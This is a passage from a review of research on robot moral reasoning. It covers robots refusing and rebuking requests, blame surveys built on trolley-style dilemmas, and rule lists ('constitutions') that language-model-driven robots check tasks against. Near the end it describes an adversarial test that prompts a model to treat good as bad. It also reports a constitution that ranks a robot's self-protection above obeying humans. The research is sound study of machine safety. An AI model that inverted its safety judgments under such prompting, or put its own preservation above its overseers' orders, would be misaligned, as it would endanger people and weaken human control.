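Before the second video, participants considered knocking over a computer clearly wrong, with an average rating of around 2. Afterwards, those who had heard Pepper ask which computer to knock over rated doing so as more permissible. Their ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than the other group's, a large effect. They also became more likely to think that the robot would approve, by about the same amount. Jackson and Williams report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For both questions, the data were over 300 times more likely if the groups differed than if they did not.

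But the two groups also heard different orders. Watching a person casually tell a robot to knock over a computer may make the act seem more acceptable, whatever the robot replies. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this. Separating the two explanations would require a group that heard the same order followed by a refusal or by silence. Participants may also have concluded that these computers were unimportant, which would change their belief about the equipment but not their norm against destroying valuable property. The study measured only participants' ratings, so it cannot show that anyone would behave differently.

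Whatever the answers to these questions, a robot should not imply that it is willing to do something it would refuse to do. Jackson and Williams proposed testing three kinds of reply: a question that draws attention to the norm (such as whether the person really wants the robot to knock over a computer), a refusal, and a rebuke. They also considered how specific a refusal should be. Saying that the robot cannot damage laboratory equipment sounds more natural than saying that it cannot knock over either of these two computers, or that it cannot damage things.

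To give any of these replies, the software must check whether an order is morally permissible before it asks for clarification. Hanson and colleagues cite later work by Jackson and Williams (2022) in support of this sequence. A robot told to punch Sean would check both possible meanings, find that both are forbidden, and refuse to punch anyone. If only one meaning of an order were permissible, the robot could ask only about that one.

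### Matching the tone to the offence

A robot that refuses an order on moral grounds tells the person who gave it that they have asked for something wrong. Linguists call this a threat to the person's "face", the public self-image that people try to protect. Briggs and colleagues expected people to respond best when the strength of this threat matched the seriousness of the request.

They tested this with 58 people, who watched videos of Pepper teaching two people the board game Battleship. One player leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent player's wallet. Pepper replies with a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations. These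 are their judgments of the robot's tone:

| Request | Mild question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | About right | Too harsh |
| Looking in the wallet | Not harsh enough | About right |

There was very strong evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint, but weaker evidence that the question was too mild for the wallet. Participants also clearly liked the robot less after it rebuked someone for wanting a hint, but not after it was too gentle about the wallet. Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards being gentle when it is unsure how serious a request is. That advice protects the robot's popularity, but the norm matters more if the request is dangerous. They themselves expect that refusals should be direct when there is a significant risk of harm, and brief when time is short.

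A second experiment, with 118 people, varied the apparent gender of the robot and of the person giving the order. Male participants liked a male-presenting robot more after it gave strong refusals, but liked a female-presenting robot less after the same behaviour. Participants also thought the robot was too polite when it refused a man. A designer who tuned refusals to please this audience would therefore make robots blunter with men and let "male" robots object more strongly than "female" ones. Hanson and colleagues warn that following such expectations closely could reinforce sexist stereotypes.

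Hanson and colleagues report that Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) studied a robot's use of human politeness strategies and recommend that robots use only some of them, under what they call "bounded proportionality".

Tone may also need to depend on who else is listening. A rebuke in front of colleagues can defend a norm more effectively than one in private, but it also humiliates the person being rebuked more. Briggs and colleagues proposed an experiment that would vary the rank of the robot and of the observers, but they had not yet run it. They add that the robot should estimate how much the person making the request is to blame, since someone who does not know a request is wrong deserves a milder answer than someone who does.

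### Appealing to a rule or to a role

Tom Williams, Qin Zhu, Ruchen Wen and their co-workers argue that robots rely too heavily on rules. They draw on Confucian role ethics, in which people become good by living their roles well, reflecting on them and practising. On this view, a robot should avoid doing wrong and also help the people around it to develop morally.

*Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, by Wen, Kim and colleagues, describes two ways a robot can refuse to help someone cheat. The robot can say that cheating is wrong, which is a norm-based answer, or that a good classmate should not help with it, which is a role-based answer. The researchers thought the norm-based answer might provoke a quick emotional reaction because it hints at punishment, while the role-based answer might have a slower but more lasting effect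 by making the listener think about what being a classmate involves.

They compared norm-based and role-based language in four online experiments with 316 participants in total. Each participant counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in two passages from an 1847 book, one about hatters and one about coopers. A Nao robot on video acted as the experimenter. Between the passages, it thanked the participant and, in two of the three conditions, added a reminder. In the norm-based condition, it reminded participants that accepting payment obliged them to provide high-quality data. In the role-based condition, it reminded them that they were paid research participants, and that a good paid participant helps researchers by providing high-quality data.

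Wen and colleagues measured how much participants' counting errors and working time changed between the passages. They also used a 21-item questionnaire to measure participants' attitudes to doing paid work well, how strongly they felt others expected it of them, and whether they intended to do it in future. The experiments differed in when participants filled in the questionnaire.

| Experiment | Participants | Order of events | Effect of the robot's words |
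|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | Questionnaire, passage, robot speaks, questionnaire, passage | None found |
| 2 | 48 | Questionnaire, passage, robot speaks, passage, questionnaire | Role-based language improved attitudes to careful work |
| 3 | 108 | Passage, robot speaks, passage, questionnaire | None found |
| 4 | 105 | Passage, robot speaks, questionnaire, passage | Role-based language reduced errors |

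Wen and colleagues had predicted that norm-based language would work better in such short sessions, but they found no benefit from it in any experiment. Their Confucian explanation of the pattern is that the questionnaire in Experiment 4 gave people a chance to reflect on their role before they returned to work, while the second passage in Experiment 2 let them practise the role before they reported their attitudes.

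This explanation came after the results, and there are reasons for caution. Only two of the 16 tests across the four experiments found that the robot's words had an effect. Experiment 2 had 16 people in each condition, and its Bayes factor was only about 3, compared with 15 in Experiment 4. Participants in Experiment 1 also filled in the questionnaire between the robot's words and the second passage, yet their work did not clearly improve. Wen and colleagues suggest this was because they had already reflected when they filled it in at the start. The questionnaire also repeatedly mentioned jobs that people are "paid to do", which resembled the role-based reminder more than the norm-based one.

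Wen, Kim and colleagues tested the explanation directly in a further experiment with 119 people, reported in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*. They replaced the questionnaire with a writing exercise. After the robot's reminder, half of the participants wrote what they thought about its words, then how convincing they found them and why. They had to spend at least three minutes and write at least 300 characters on each part.

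Those who did the exercise made an average of 3.6 fewer errors on the second passage than on the first, compared with 0.2 fewer for the others. There was moderate evidence that the exercise worked equally well whether the robot had mentioned a norm or a role. The advantage of role-based language in Experiment 4 may therefore have come from the wording of the questionnaire.

The follow-up had no group that wrote about careful work without first hearing a reminder from the robot. Writing for six minutes about why accuracy matters might improve people's counting even without that reminder.

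### Robots as moral advisors

The Nao in these experiments gave moral advice by telling people what they owed to others. Wen and colleagues mention related studies in which robots encouraged honesty by appealing to norms, roles or a person's identity. In other work, they found that people's cultural orientation influenced how a robot's moral advice affected them. They also note that people can respond differently to advice when they interact with a robot than when they only watch one, so results from online videos may not carry over to a workplace.

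It also matters whom a robot advisor works for. Wen and colleagues chose careful work as their norm because many online workers say they value it, but the robot reminded participants of their duties to the researchers paying them without mentioning any duties the researchers had to them. The researchers acknowledge that companies could use persuasive robots to encourage overwork, and governments could use them to promote compliance with unjust laws. A worker told that a good team member stays late may find this harder to challenge than a plain order, because objecting can seem like admitting to being a bad team member.

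### Whether roles replace rules or supply them

Role ethics can also affect how a robot reaches its decisions. Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, built what they describe as the first software to put roles at the centre of a robot's moral reasoning. It stores norms in this form:

C ∧ Rel(aᵢ, aⱼ, Roleᵢ, Roleⱼ) ⇒ D Act

In each norm, C is the context, Rel records the roles two agents have towards each other, and D marks the action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For example, one norm forbids a teacher from giving a student answers while the student is taking an exam. When someone asks for an action, the program looks for norms that forbid it and whose context and roles match its stored facts. When it refuses, it can mention the context, the role or both.

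Wen and colleagues showed 120 people videos of such refusals. Giving some reason generally worked better than a bare statement that the robot could not do it, but which reason worked best varied:

| Robot's role | Request it refuses | Most helpful information |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Tell its supervisor, Riley, to take out the rubbish | The role |
| Teacher | Give a student an answer during an exam | The context |
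| Teammate | Fetch a toolbox that a colleague is using | Either |
| Friend | Hide a meeting from a friend | Little difference, though any reason made the decision clearer |

Each role came with only one request, so the study cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the request. Still, the results for the teacher and the subordinate have plausible explanations. A robot that says it can't give the answer because it is the student's teacher seems to imply that it would give the answer if it weren't. A robot that says it can't give Riley orders because it is at work doesn't mention that Riley is its supervisor. Wen and colleagues warn that the wrong reason can even excuse the act. For example, a robot that refuses to steal something because the trip would be noisy during quiet hours implies that stealing at another time would be fine.

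In this program, the rules come from roles. Its norms have the same parts as those in earlier designs, but their conditions also include a relationship. Even the sentence about what a good classmate should not do is a rule. Wen and colleagues accept that norms determine what is appropriate in a role and that people's roles determine which norms apply to them.

A defender of rules can go further and argue that people need rules to judge the roles themselves. A getaway driver may do everything a good accomplice should, so people need a standard from outside the role to explain why nobody should take it on, or why a subordinate should refuse a criminal order. Rules also protect those who have no relationship with the robot. The builder's robot wrongs the neighbour by tearing a board off the fence, although the neighbour is neither its supervisor nor its teammate. A Confucian could answer that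 neighbours have duties to each other, and that being an accomplice is not one of the relationships through which people become good. But deciding which relationships count seems to require a further norm.

The strongest argument for roles is that they come before rules, and any list of rules describes a role incompletely. A robot teacher could obey the rule about exam answers just by refusing. A good teacher might also calm the student down and go over the method after the exam. Human teachers do such things without a separate rule for each because they understand the purpose of a teacher. Arnold and Scheutz wanted robots to similarly understand a norm's purpose, and a role could give many norms the same purpose. Wen and colleagues also cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that rule-based theories are hard to adapt to varied situations and new technologies.

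This is a strong argument about how people learn to be good, but nobody in these studies built a robot that works out unwritten duties from its role. Wen and colleagues' program retrieves only the norms that programmers have stored, so giving it the role of teacher has no effect unless someone has also written down what teachers must do. A large language model could probably suggest how a good teacher would help the student after the exam, but the studies did not test one. Williams and his co-workers themselves recommend combining roles with rules.

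Roles can conflict, as rules do. When a patient asks a care robot to hide a missed dose, its role as his companion may give it a reason to agree, while its role as the doctor's assistant gives it a reason to refuse. Role ethics explains the source of both duties, but someone still has to decide which role takes priority.

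## What people expect of a robot facing a moral conflict

When two of a robot's duties conflict, its designers can ask people which one they want it to keep. Psychologists have been asking this question since 2015, mostly with a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is checking a rail switch and notices four miners on a train that has lost its brakes. If the train keeps going, it will hit a wall and kill them. Switching it onto a side rail would save them but kill one miner working there. A strict duty never to kill forbids using the switch, while a utilitarian would use it.

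### One miner or four

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, put this case to 316 people in two online experiments. They report that participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more than the repairman for leaving the train alone.

In the second experiment, participants learned what the repairman or robot had done and then judged the decision. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, later summarised the results, with blame on a scale from 0 to 100:

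| Decision | Participants who called it wrong | Average blame |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman switches the train | 49% | 60 |
| Repairman leaves it alone | 15% | 12 |
| Robot switches the train | 13% | 40 |
| Robot leaves it alone | 30% | 29 |

Participants were clearly more willing to accept the sacrifice from a robot than from a human, but they still blamed the robot more for switching the train than for leaving it alone. A designer who cared only about avoiding blame would therefore have had this robot leave the train alone. The robot was "blamed more for not acting" only in comparison with the human repairman, whom participants hardly blamed at all for doing nothing.

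The evidence about expectations is weaker. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed the first experiment, in which 73.5% of participants thought the robot was permitted to switch the train and 65.4% thought the repairman was. With 127 participants, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.36). They add that unpublished replications found no difference between what people permit robots and humans to do.

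### Pictures and wording

The phrase "state-of-the-art repair robot" doesn't tell people what the robot looks like. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) added drawings of the agent, which was a human, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system. In the first and third of its three experiments, which had 633, 941 and 423 participants, people judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human, but judged the mechanical robot differently. The two robots had identical descriptions, so Malle and Scheutz concluded that appearance alone can change people's moral judgments.

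The experiments don't give that conclusion enough support. In the first, the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The second failed to replicate the first, because participants blamed every kind of agent, including the mechanical robot, more for acting than for not acting. The third found the expected pattern again, but only weakly. For the drawn robot, p was 0.08. For a version without drawings, the paper reports p = 0.031, which appears to come from a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test gives about 0.06.

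Researchers at the University of Helsinki found a different effect of appearance. People thought a decision less ethical when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot did (Neuroscience News, *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality*). So a humanlike face may lead people to judge a robot as they would a person, or more harshly than they would either a person or an ordinary machine.

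Wording also matters. Half of the participants in the first 2016 experiment read that the agent might "switch the train onto the side rail", and half read that it might "direct the train toward the single miner". The two phrases describe the same act, but the difference between the human and the mechanical robot appeared only with the first.

Scheutz and Malle's own experiment, with 199 people, changed how the miner dies. In their story, hitting him slows the train, so the agent uses him as a means of saving the others. Many deontologists consider this worse than causing a death as a side effect, and the doctrine of double effect forbids it. Participants now judged both agents alike. About 36% thought it wrong to sacrifice the miner and 16% thought it wrong not to, and average blame was 41.6 for acting and 21.5 for not acting.

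Perhaps people forbid robots and humans equally to use someone as a means. But Scheutz and Malle point out that some participants in 2015 may already have read the story as one about using someone as a means, and that the new version twice mentioned saving the four miners. The new version also used the phrase "toward the single miner", and in 2016 that phrase alone had removed the difference between how people judged robots and humans.

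The experiment also shows that comparing agents can shift people's answers. Participants judged one agent and then the other in the same situation. Among those who judged the human first, 14% thought he was wrong to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who judged the robot first.

### Japan and the United States

Almost all the early participants were American, so Komatsu and colleagues ran the mine story in Japan, where they analysed answers from 503 people. They then ran a harsher version in both countries at once. In this version, the agent can stop the train by opening a chute that drops a worker onto the tracks along with the load.

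Japanese participants were more willing to let a robot open the chute (50.6%) than a human (39.7%). Americans were about equally willing to let either do it (54.8% for a robot and 56.8% for a human). The researchers had predicted this from an earlier finding that people in Japan, who tend to keep the same social relationships for life, are more reluctant to sacrifice someone. They reasoned that this reluctance would not extend to robots.

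Blame followed a similar pattern in both countries. The table shows average blame in these experiments and in the two 2016 experiments that found a difference between humans and mechanical robots.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first (neutral wording) | 48 | 28 | 24 | 31 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third (text only) | 53 | 22 | 26 | 26 |
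| Malle and Scheutz, third (with drawings) | 50 | 32 | 34 | 39 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, first (Japan) | 38 | 22 | 36 | 30 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, second (both countries) | 41 | 14 | 42 | 24 |

In every row, the robot gets more blame than the human for doing nothing. The experiments differ on whether the robot gets more blame for doing nothing than for acting, and in the largest one it gets far less for doing nothing. Komatsu and colleagues report that across a series of American studies with over 3,000 participants, the difference between humans and robots averaged about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small. The difference was not statistically significant in their own American sample.

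Researchers suspect that people judge humans and robots differently because of how they see humans. People can imagine freezing at the switch, so they forgive the repairman, but they find it harder to imagine why a robot would hold back. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a drone study that fits this explanation. People read about a strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. They blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. In the mine dilemma, people had blamed the human more for acting, so judgments of the human reversed with the setting, while those of the machines stayed fairly even.

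### Reminding people of the programmers

The stories so far present the robot as if it had made the decision itself. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about the same mine story, but told some of them that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. Another group judged the engineers for programming it to switch the train.

| Whom participants judged | Switching is permissible | They should switch, or program the robot to |
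|---|---|---|
| The repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| The robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot, described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The first two rows don't differ significantly on either question, which agrees with the unpublished replications. Mentioning the engineers lowered support for the sacrifice, even though the first group that judged a robot presumably knew that every robot has programmers. Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to stricter standards than a repairman at the switch because programmers have time to think.

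The paper describes the answers about programmed robots and engineers as markedly more deontological. That is a strong description, since more than 60% in both groups still favoured the sacrifice, and on the second question neither group differed significantly from those who judged the repairman. The last row is still the most useful for designers because it is the only one about a decision they make.

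### Everyday duties

Because few companion robots will ever control a train, Wächter and Lindner had Immanuel, their talking robot head, tell 30 students about three domestic situations as well as the mine. In one, Jonas could lie to Mr Smith. In another, a childcare robot could let a ten-year-old watch a film that the child's parent had forbidden. In the third, a shopping robot that always puts its owner's change in a box for an orphanage was given 10 euros too much. It could donate the extra money or return it to the cashier, who would otherwise have to make up the loss.

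Students first said what the robot should do, then heard what it had done and rated its blame. These are the median ratings, with the option that the researchers considered utilitarian on the left:

| Situation | Utilitarian option | Blame | Other option | Blame | Students preferring each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Smith | Lie | 35 | Do not lie | 10 | 16 and 14 |
| Childcare | Allow the film | 80 | Obey the parent | 0 | 2 and 28 |
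| Shopping | Donate the money | 70 | Return the money | 0 | 3 and 27 |
| Mine | Save four | 30 | Save one | 50 | 24 and 6 |

Wächter and Lindner added up the blame ratings across four decisions. A utilitarian robot would receive 215 points of blame and a rule-following one 60, so they recommend rules or ranked values for companion robots. However, each decision the students judged was made by a different robot, so no student rated a robot that was consistently utilitarian or rule-following.

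The total also depends on how the researchers interpreted utilitarianism. They assumed that allowing the film would produce more happiness, which ignores the parent's distress and the chance that nobody would hire the robot again. They acknowledged that a utilitarian might be indifferent about the 10 euros, since somebody benefits either way. If their utilitarian robot obeyed the parent and returned the money, its total would fall from 215 to 65, almost the same as the rule-follower's. The ratings are therefore good evidence that these students objected to breaking a parent's rule or keeping a cashier's money, but poor evidence against utilitarianism, since a utilitarian can object to both.

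Other research suggests that people sometimes hold robots to stricter duties than humans. In the eight experiments of *Innocence over utilitarianism*, with 3,752 participants, a rescuer had to save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it saved the innocent person, and a web survey of about 19,000 people found the same preference. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. It also found that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, although they accept disobedience from both human and robot nurses when an order would violate a patient's autonomy.

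### Whether the results conflict

Wächter and Lindner's study and the mine studies agree on the mine dilemma, the one situation they share, even though the mine studies seem to suggest that people want utilitarian robots and Wächter and Lindner's study seems to suggest that they don't. Twenty-four of Wächter and Lindner's 30 students wanted the robot to save the four miners. The students' blame ratings for the two decisions in the mine did not differ significantly.

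The comparisons in the studies also differed. Malle and his co-workers compared a robot with a human who made the same decision, while Wächter and Lindner compared two decisions by a robot and didn't include a human. People would probably also blame a human babysitter who let a child watch a forbidden film, so the students' answers can't show that people want robots to be stricter about duties than humans are.

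A difference in stakes explains much of the rest. Breaking the ban on killing saves three more lives than keeping it, while breaking the parent's rule lets a child watch a film. Someone who weighs duties against each other, as Ross did, could approve of the robot switching the train and still want it to turn off the film. The students' answers fit this view better than they fit strict utilitarianism or absolute duties.

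But stakes can't explain the sea rescue, where people preferred saving one life to saving two. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes over 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes, and humans more by their intentions. If so, people should want a robot to save the two, unless they count an innocent person's survival as a better outcome. It seems simpler to say that they apply another of Ross's duties, treating people as they deserve.

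In a further exception cited by Chen and Xie, Kneer and Viehoff (2025) found that when resources were scarce, people more often wanted an AI than a human to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which reviews research on blame, likewise finds that people blame artificial agents less than humans in some settings and as much or more in others.

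In the examples here, people's answers depend on which duties conflict and who would be worse off, so a designer can't settle the matter by choosing a theory that people like. A better experiment would keep the duty fixed and give the robot increasingly strong reasons to break it. For example, the childcare robot could break the parent's rule first for a film, then to comfort a frightened child, then to get the child out of a burning room. The results would show roughly how strong a reason must be before people think it outweighs the duty, which is the number a planner with weighted norms needs.

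### Expectation, blame and what is right

Asking people in advance what a robot should do tells a designer which behaviour is likely to surprise users. If 28 out of 30 people want a childcare robot to obey the parent, a robot that doesn't will shock its users, and the manufacturer needs a very good reason for building it that way. Opinion split almost evenly on whether the robot should lie to Mr Smith, so many users will object whichever rule the designer picks. Some students suggested that the robot look for another way to motivate him, an option the story had left out.

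Such questions assume that the robot will decide. Bigman and Gray found that people dislike machines making moral decisions about life and death, according to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. Someone can think that the repair robot should save the four miners and also that the company should never have put a robot in charge of the switch.

After an agent breaks a norm, people decide how much to blame it by considering whether it meant to, whether it could have avoided doing so, and whether its reasons were good. Blame ratings are therefore most useful to designers for predicting complaints and working out when a robot owes someone an explanation.

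Blame ratings are of limited use for choosing a robot's rules, because a low rating doesn't always mean approval. In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, about 18% of people who judged the robot objected, when explaining their blame ratings, that a robot was not a proper target of blame. Fewer than 5% raised this kind of objection when asked what the robot was permitted to do. Some people who think a robot can't deserve blame set the slider to zero, and others blame its programmers instead. A company could therefore lower its robot's blame ratings by making it look more like a simple machine, without improving its decisions.

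None of these answers establishes what is right. The single miner has the same claim not to be killed whether or not the robot has a face, and whether the story is worded "onto the side rail" or "toward the single miner". Since people's judgments shift with such details, at least some of those judgments must be mistaken. This supports Hooker and Kim's objection to building machine ethics on intuitions, but surveys can still help someone find the right rule. The students' reasons are often more helpful than ratings such as a median of 70, because a designer can check whether the reasons are good. Several students noticed that the cashier would have to pay for an honest mistake, and seven noticed that the orphanage would still get three euros.

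### Justifying a broken norm

When moral norms conflict, some people may disagree with whichever one a robot follows. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* tested what the robot can say to them, in three experiments with 3,596 participants. The paper distinguishes an explanation, which gives the robot's reason for acting, from a justification, which also names the norm or value the act upheld.

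Suppose a care robot has told a doctor that a patient missed a dose, and the patient is angry that it broke his confidence. The robot could explain that it told the doctor because she asked. Or it could justify telling her by saying that she might otherwise have raised his dose to a dangerous level, and that protecting him from harm mattered more than keeping the secret.

Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among participants who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for breaking a norm and still consider it generally competent to make trustworthy decisions. This helps designers, since no rule for the evenly divided cases will please everyone. It also fits the idea that people forgive the repairman because they can imagine his reasons. A robot that states its reasons might earn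 some of the same leniency for not diverting a train, though the robot in the mine experiments had no chance to speak.

*Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf) compared apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory study of robots that had failed in either competence or integrity. Failures of integrity damaged moral trust more than failures of competence. After either kind of failure, denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

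How a robot should speak may depend on the stakes. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people found chatbots with a warm style more trustworthy when little was at stake. In serious cases, they attributed more moral agency to a chatbot that sounded competent, especially if it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. A robot might therefore apologise gently for interrupting a conversation but explain its reasoning plainly after reporting a missed dose.

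Justifications also carry a risk. The experiments measured only how trustworthy the robot seemed, and a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any act, even one caused by a programming error. People may trust the robot more after hearing it. If the patient's robot drew its answers from its ranked rules, as Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot does, he could ask which rule had outweighed keeping his confidence and object to the ranking.

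## Written rules for robots run by language models

A large language model can read a rule in ordinary English, so a designer no longer has to turn "do not hand a knife to a child" into a formula before a robot can use it. The designer adds the rule to the model's prompt, the text it receives with each request, and asks the model to check every instruction against the rule. Researchers call a list of such rules a robot constitution. This method is much easier to apply than deontic logic but less reliable, because a language model may overlook or misread a sentence in its prompt.

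### Google's first robot constitution

Google DeepMind wrote an early constitution for robots that collected training data in its offices. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe 53 robots that made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four buildings over seven months. The robots found their own tasks, in three steps:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, described the scene in front of the robot and listed the objects in it.
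2. A language model read the description and the constitution, then proposed tasks.
3. A language model checked each proposed task against the constitution. It either picked a way to carry out the task or rejected it with a reason, usually the number of the rule that the task would break.

When the proposed task was to cut paper with scissors, for example, the model rejected it under the rule about sharp objects. These are the rules, slightly shortened:

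| Group | Rules |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Do not injure a human being. Protect your own existence unless this conflicts with the first rule. Obey human orders unless this conflicts with either of the other two. |
| Safety | Do not attempt tasks involving people, animals or other living things. Do not touch sharp or electrical objects. |
| Embodiment | Do not lift anything heavier than a book. Do not attempt tasks that need two arms. |
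| Guidance | Follow the human's command, if there is one. |

The foundational rules are Asimov's laws with two changes. Ahn and colleagues dropped the clause against letting people come to harm, because their robots could do little to prevent it. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. These rules would have allowed Speedy, the robot in Asimov's "Runaround", to abandon the selenium he was sent to fetch and the two engineers who needed it to survive.

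The Independent's *Google reveals new 'robot constitution'* presented the rules as a way to stop robots from accidentally killing people. The rules do this mainly by keeping robots away from people, and they ban all tasks involving living things. A robot that picks up snacks and sponges can work under that ban, but a care robot could not.

Ahn and colleagues tested the constitution in five scenes that contained people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals. They used three versions of the prompt for proposing tasks, then had a model check the proposed tasks against the constitution. They counted a task as "safe" only if it was also feasible.

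| Prompt for proposing tasks | Safe proposals | Tasks left after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 | 13 safe, 2 unsafe |
| Contains no rules | 9 of 50 | 8 safe, 6 unsafe |
| Contains the constitution | 35 of 50 | 25 safe, 5 unsafe |

Adding the constitution to the first prompt raised the share of safe proposals from 18% to 70%, and the check raised it to 83%. The check caught 34 of the 36 unsafe tasks when the first prompt had encouraged them, but only 10 of 15 when the first prompt contained the constitution. One likely explanation is that a model with the rules in its prompt proposes only unsafe tasks that it fails to identify as unsafe, and it often fails again when it checks them against the same rules. The numbers are small, so this explanation is tentative.

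In a more ordinary sample of 64 scenes, 31 of the 259 proposed tasks were unsuitable, and the check caught 17 of them (55%). It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, which Ahn and colleagues consider a better mistake than accepting unsuitable ones. All 14 unsuitable tasks it missed were for a mode in which a person controls the robot remotely, and the operators refused to carry them out.

Ahn and colleagues also used safeguards outside the prompt. The robots stopped moving if the force on their joints passed a limit, staff removed dangerous objects from the rooms, and a supervisor kept the robots in view and could switch them off.

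### Rules generated from imagined accidents

A home contains far more hazards than anyone can list by hand. A robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, or serve peanuts to someone allergic to them. Semantic safety means avoiding such harms, which depend on the meaning of a situation and not just on forces and distances. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used AI models to generate both hazardous situations and rules to prevent them.

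The researchers started from videos of robots and people doing everyday chores. In one case, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was given a harmless tabletop scene and suggested adding a chainsaw, which an image generator then drew in. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, each with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions. Grasping the chainsaw to cut off a table leg is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the dining table. In the same step, Gemini wrote rules to prevent the undesirable actions, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

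Gemini also turned American hospital records of injuries into questions. In one, a man slicing carrots considers doing it without the slicer's guard. The full collection, the ASIMOV benchmark, contains nearly three million actions and instructions. People judged whether 1,140 of these were undesirable.

The image process produced thousands of rules, many of them repetitive. To turn them into a constitution, a program considered one rule at a time and added it only if it raised no ethical problem and did not overlap with a rule already on the list. Another program then amended the rules:

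1. A language model invents a situation in which following the rule would be wrong.
2. It rewrites the rule to deal with that situation.
3. It repeats both steps until it finds no more such situations, or until it reaches a set number of rounds.

Applying this process to Asimov's First Law produced a scenario in which a robot surgeon refuses a life-saving operation because cutting the patient would injure him. The amendment required the robot to minimise harm.

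This amendment replaces a duty not to harm with a calculation of how to minimise harm. Like Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, a robot that minimises harm might injure one person to spare two others. An exception for treatment the patient has agreed to would have solved the surgeon's problem while keeping the ban. Anyone who wants a robot with firm duties would therefore have to check whether each amended rule is still a duty. Sermanet and colleagues themselves advise caution about constitutions that perform well by maximising the overall good, since individuals may suffer as a result.

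### How much the constitutions helped

Sermanet and colleagues tested a constitution by putting it in a prompt with a context, an instruction and any accompanying image, then asking the model whether the instruction violated the constitution. The model could also give a reason, cite a rule by number and suggest a safer action. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini answered that this broke the second rule, about fire and other hazards, and that the robot should turn off the stove first. A user can look up the cited rule, but the citation does not prove that the rule shaped the verdict.

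Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions by how often the model's verdicts matched the human labels. They tested each one in a normal mode, where the model answered the question, and in an adversarial mode, where they prompted it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution strictly.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
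| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended 10 times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended 5 times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended 10 times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

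The paper's main result, the 84.3% in the last row, is an average of the two modes. In the normal mode, the constitution in that row scored only 4.1 percentage points higher than no constitution. Even this may overstate its advantage, because it was the best of 339 constitutions and its score was probably due in part to luck.

Amending the 32 rules from images raised their average from 68.7% to 80.6%. Most of this gain came from the adversarial mode. In the normal mode, the original 32 rules scored 4.5 points lower than using no rules, while the amended rules scored 3.1 points higher. Amending Asimov's laws ten times made them worse in both modes.

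Short constitutions can do very well in the normal mode. "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, although it barely specifies what counts as harm, so the model must be relying on what it learned in training. When the prompt reverses good and bad, a short constitution provides little other guidance. A specific rule, such as not leaving a fenced area, means the same thing either way. Sermanet and colleagues therefore recommend more detail where the underlying model might be compromised, but the best constitution is almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. Few people would read it closely, and it would slow down every decision. The amended science-fiction list is 24 times shorter and scored only 2 points less on average.

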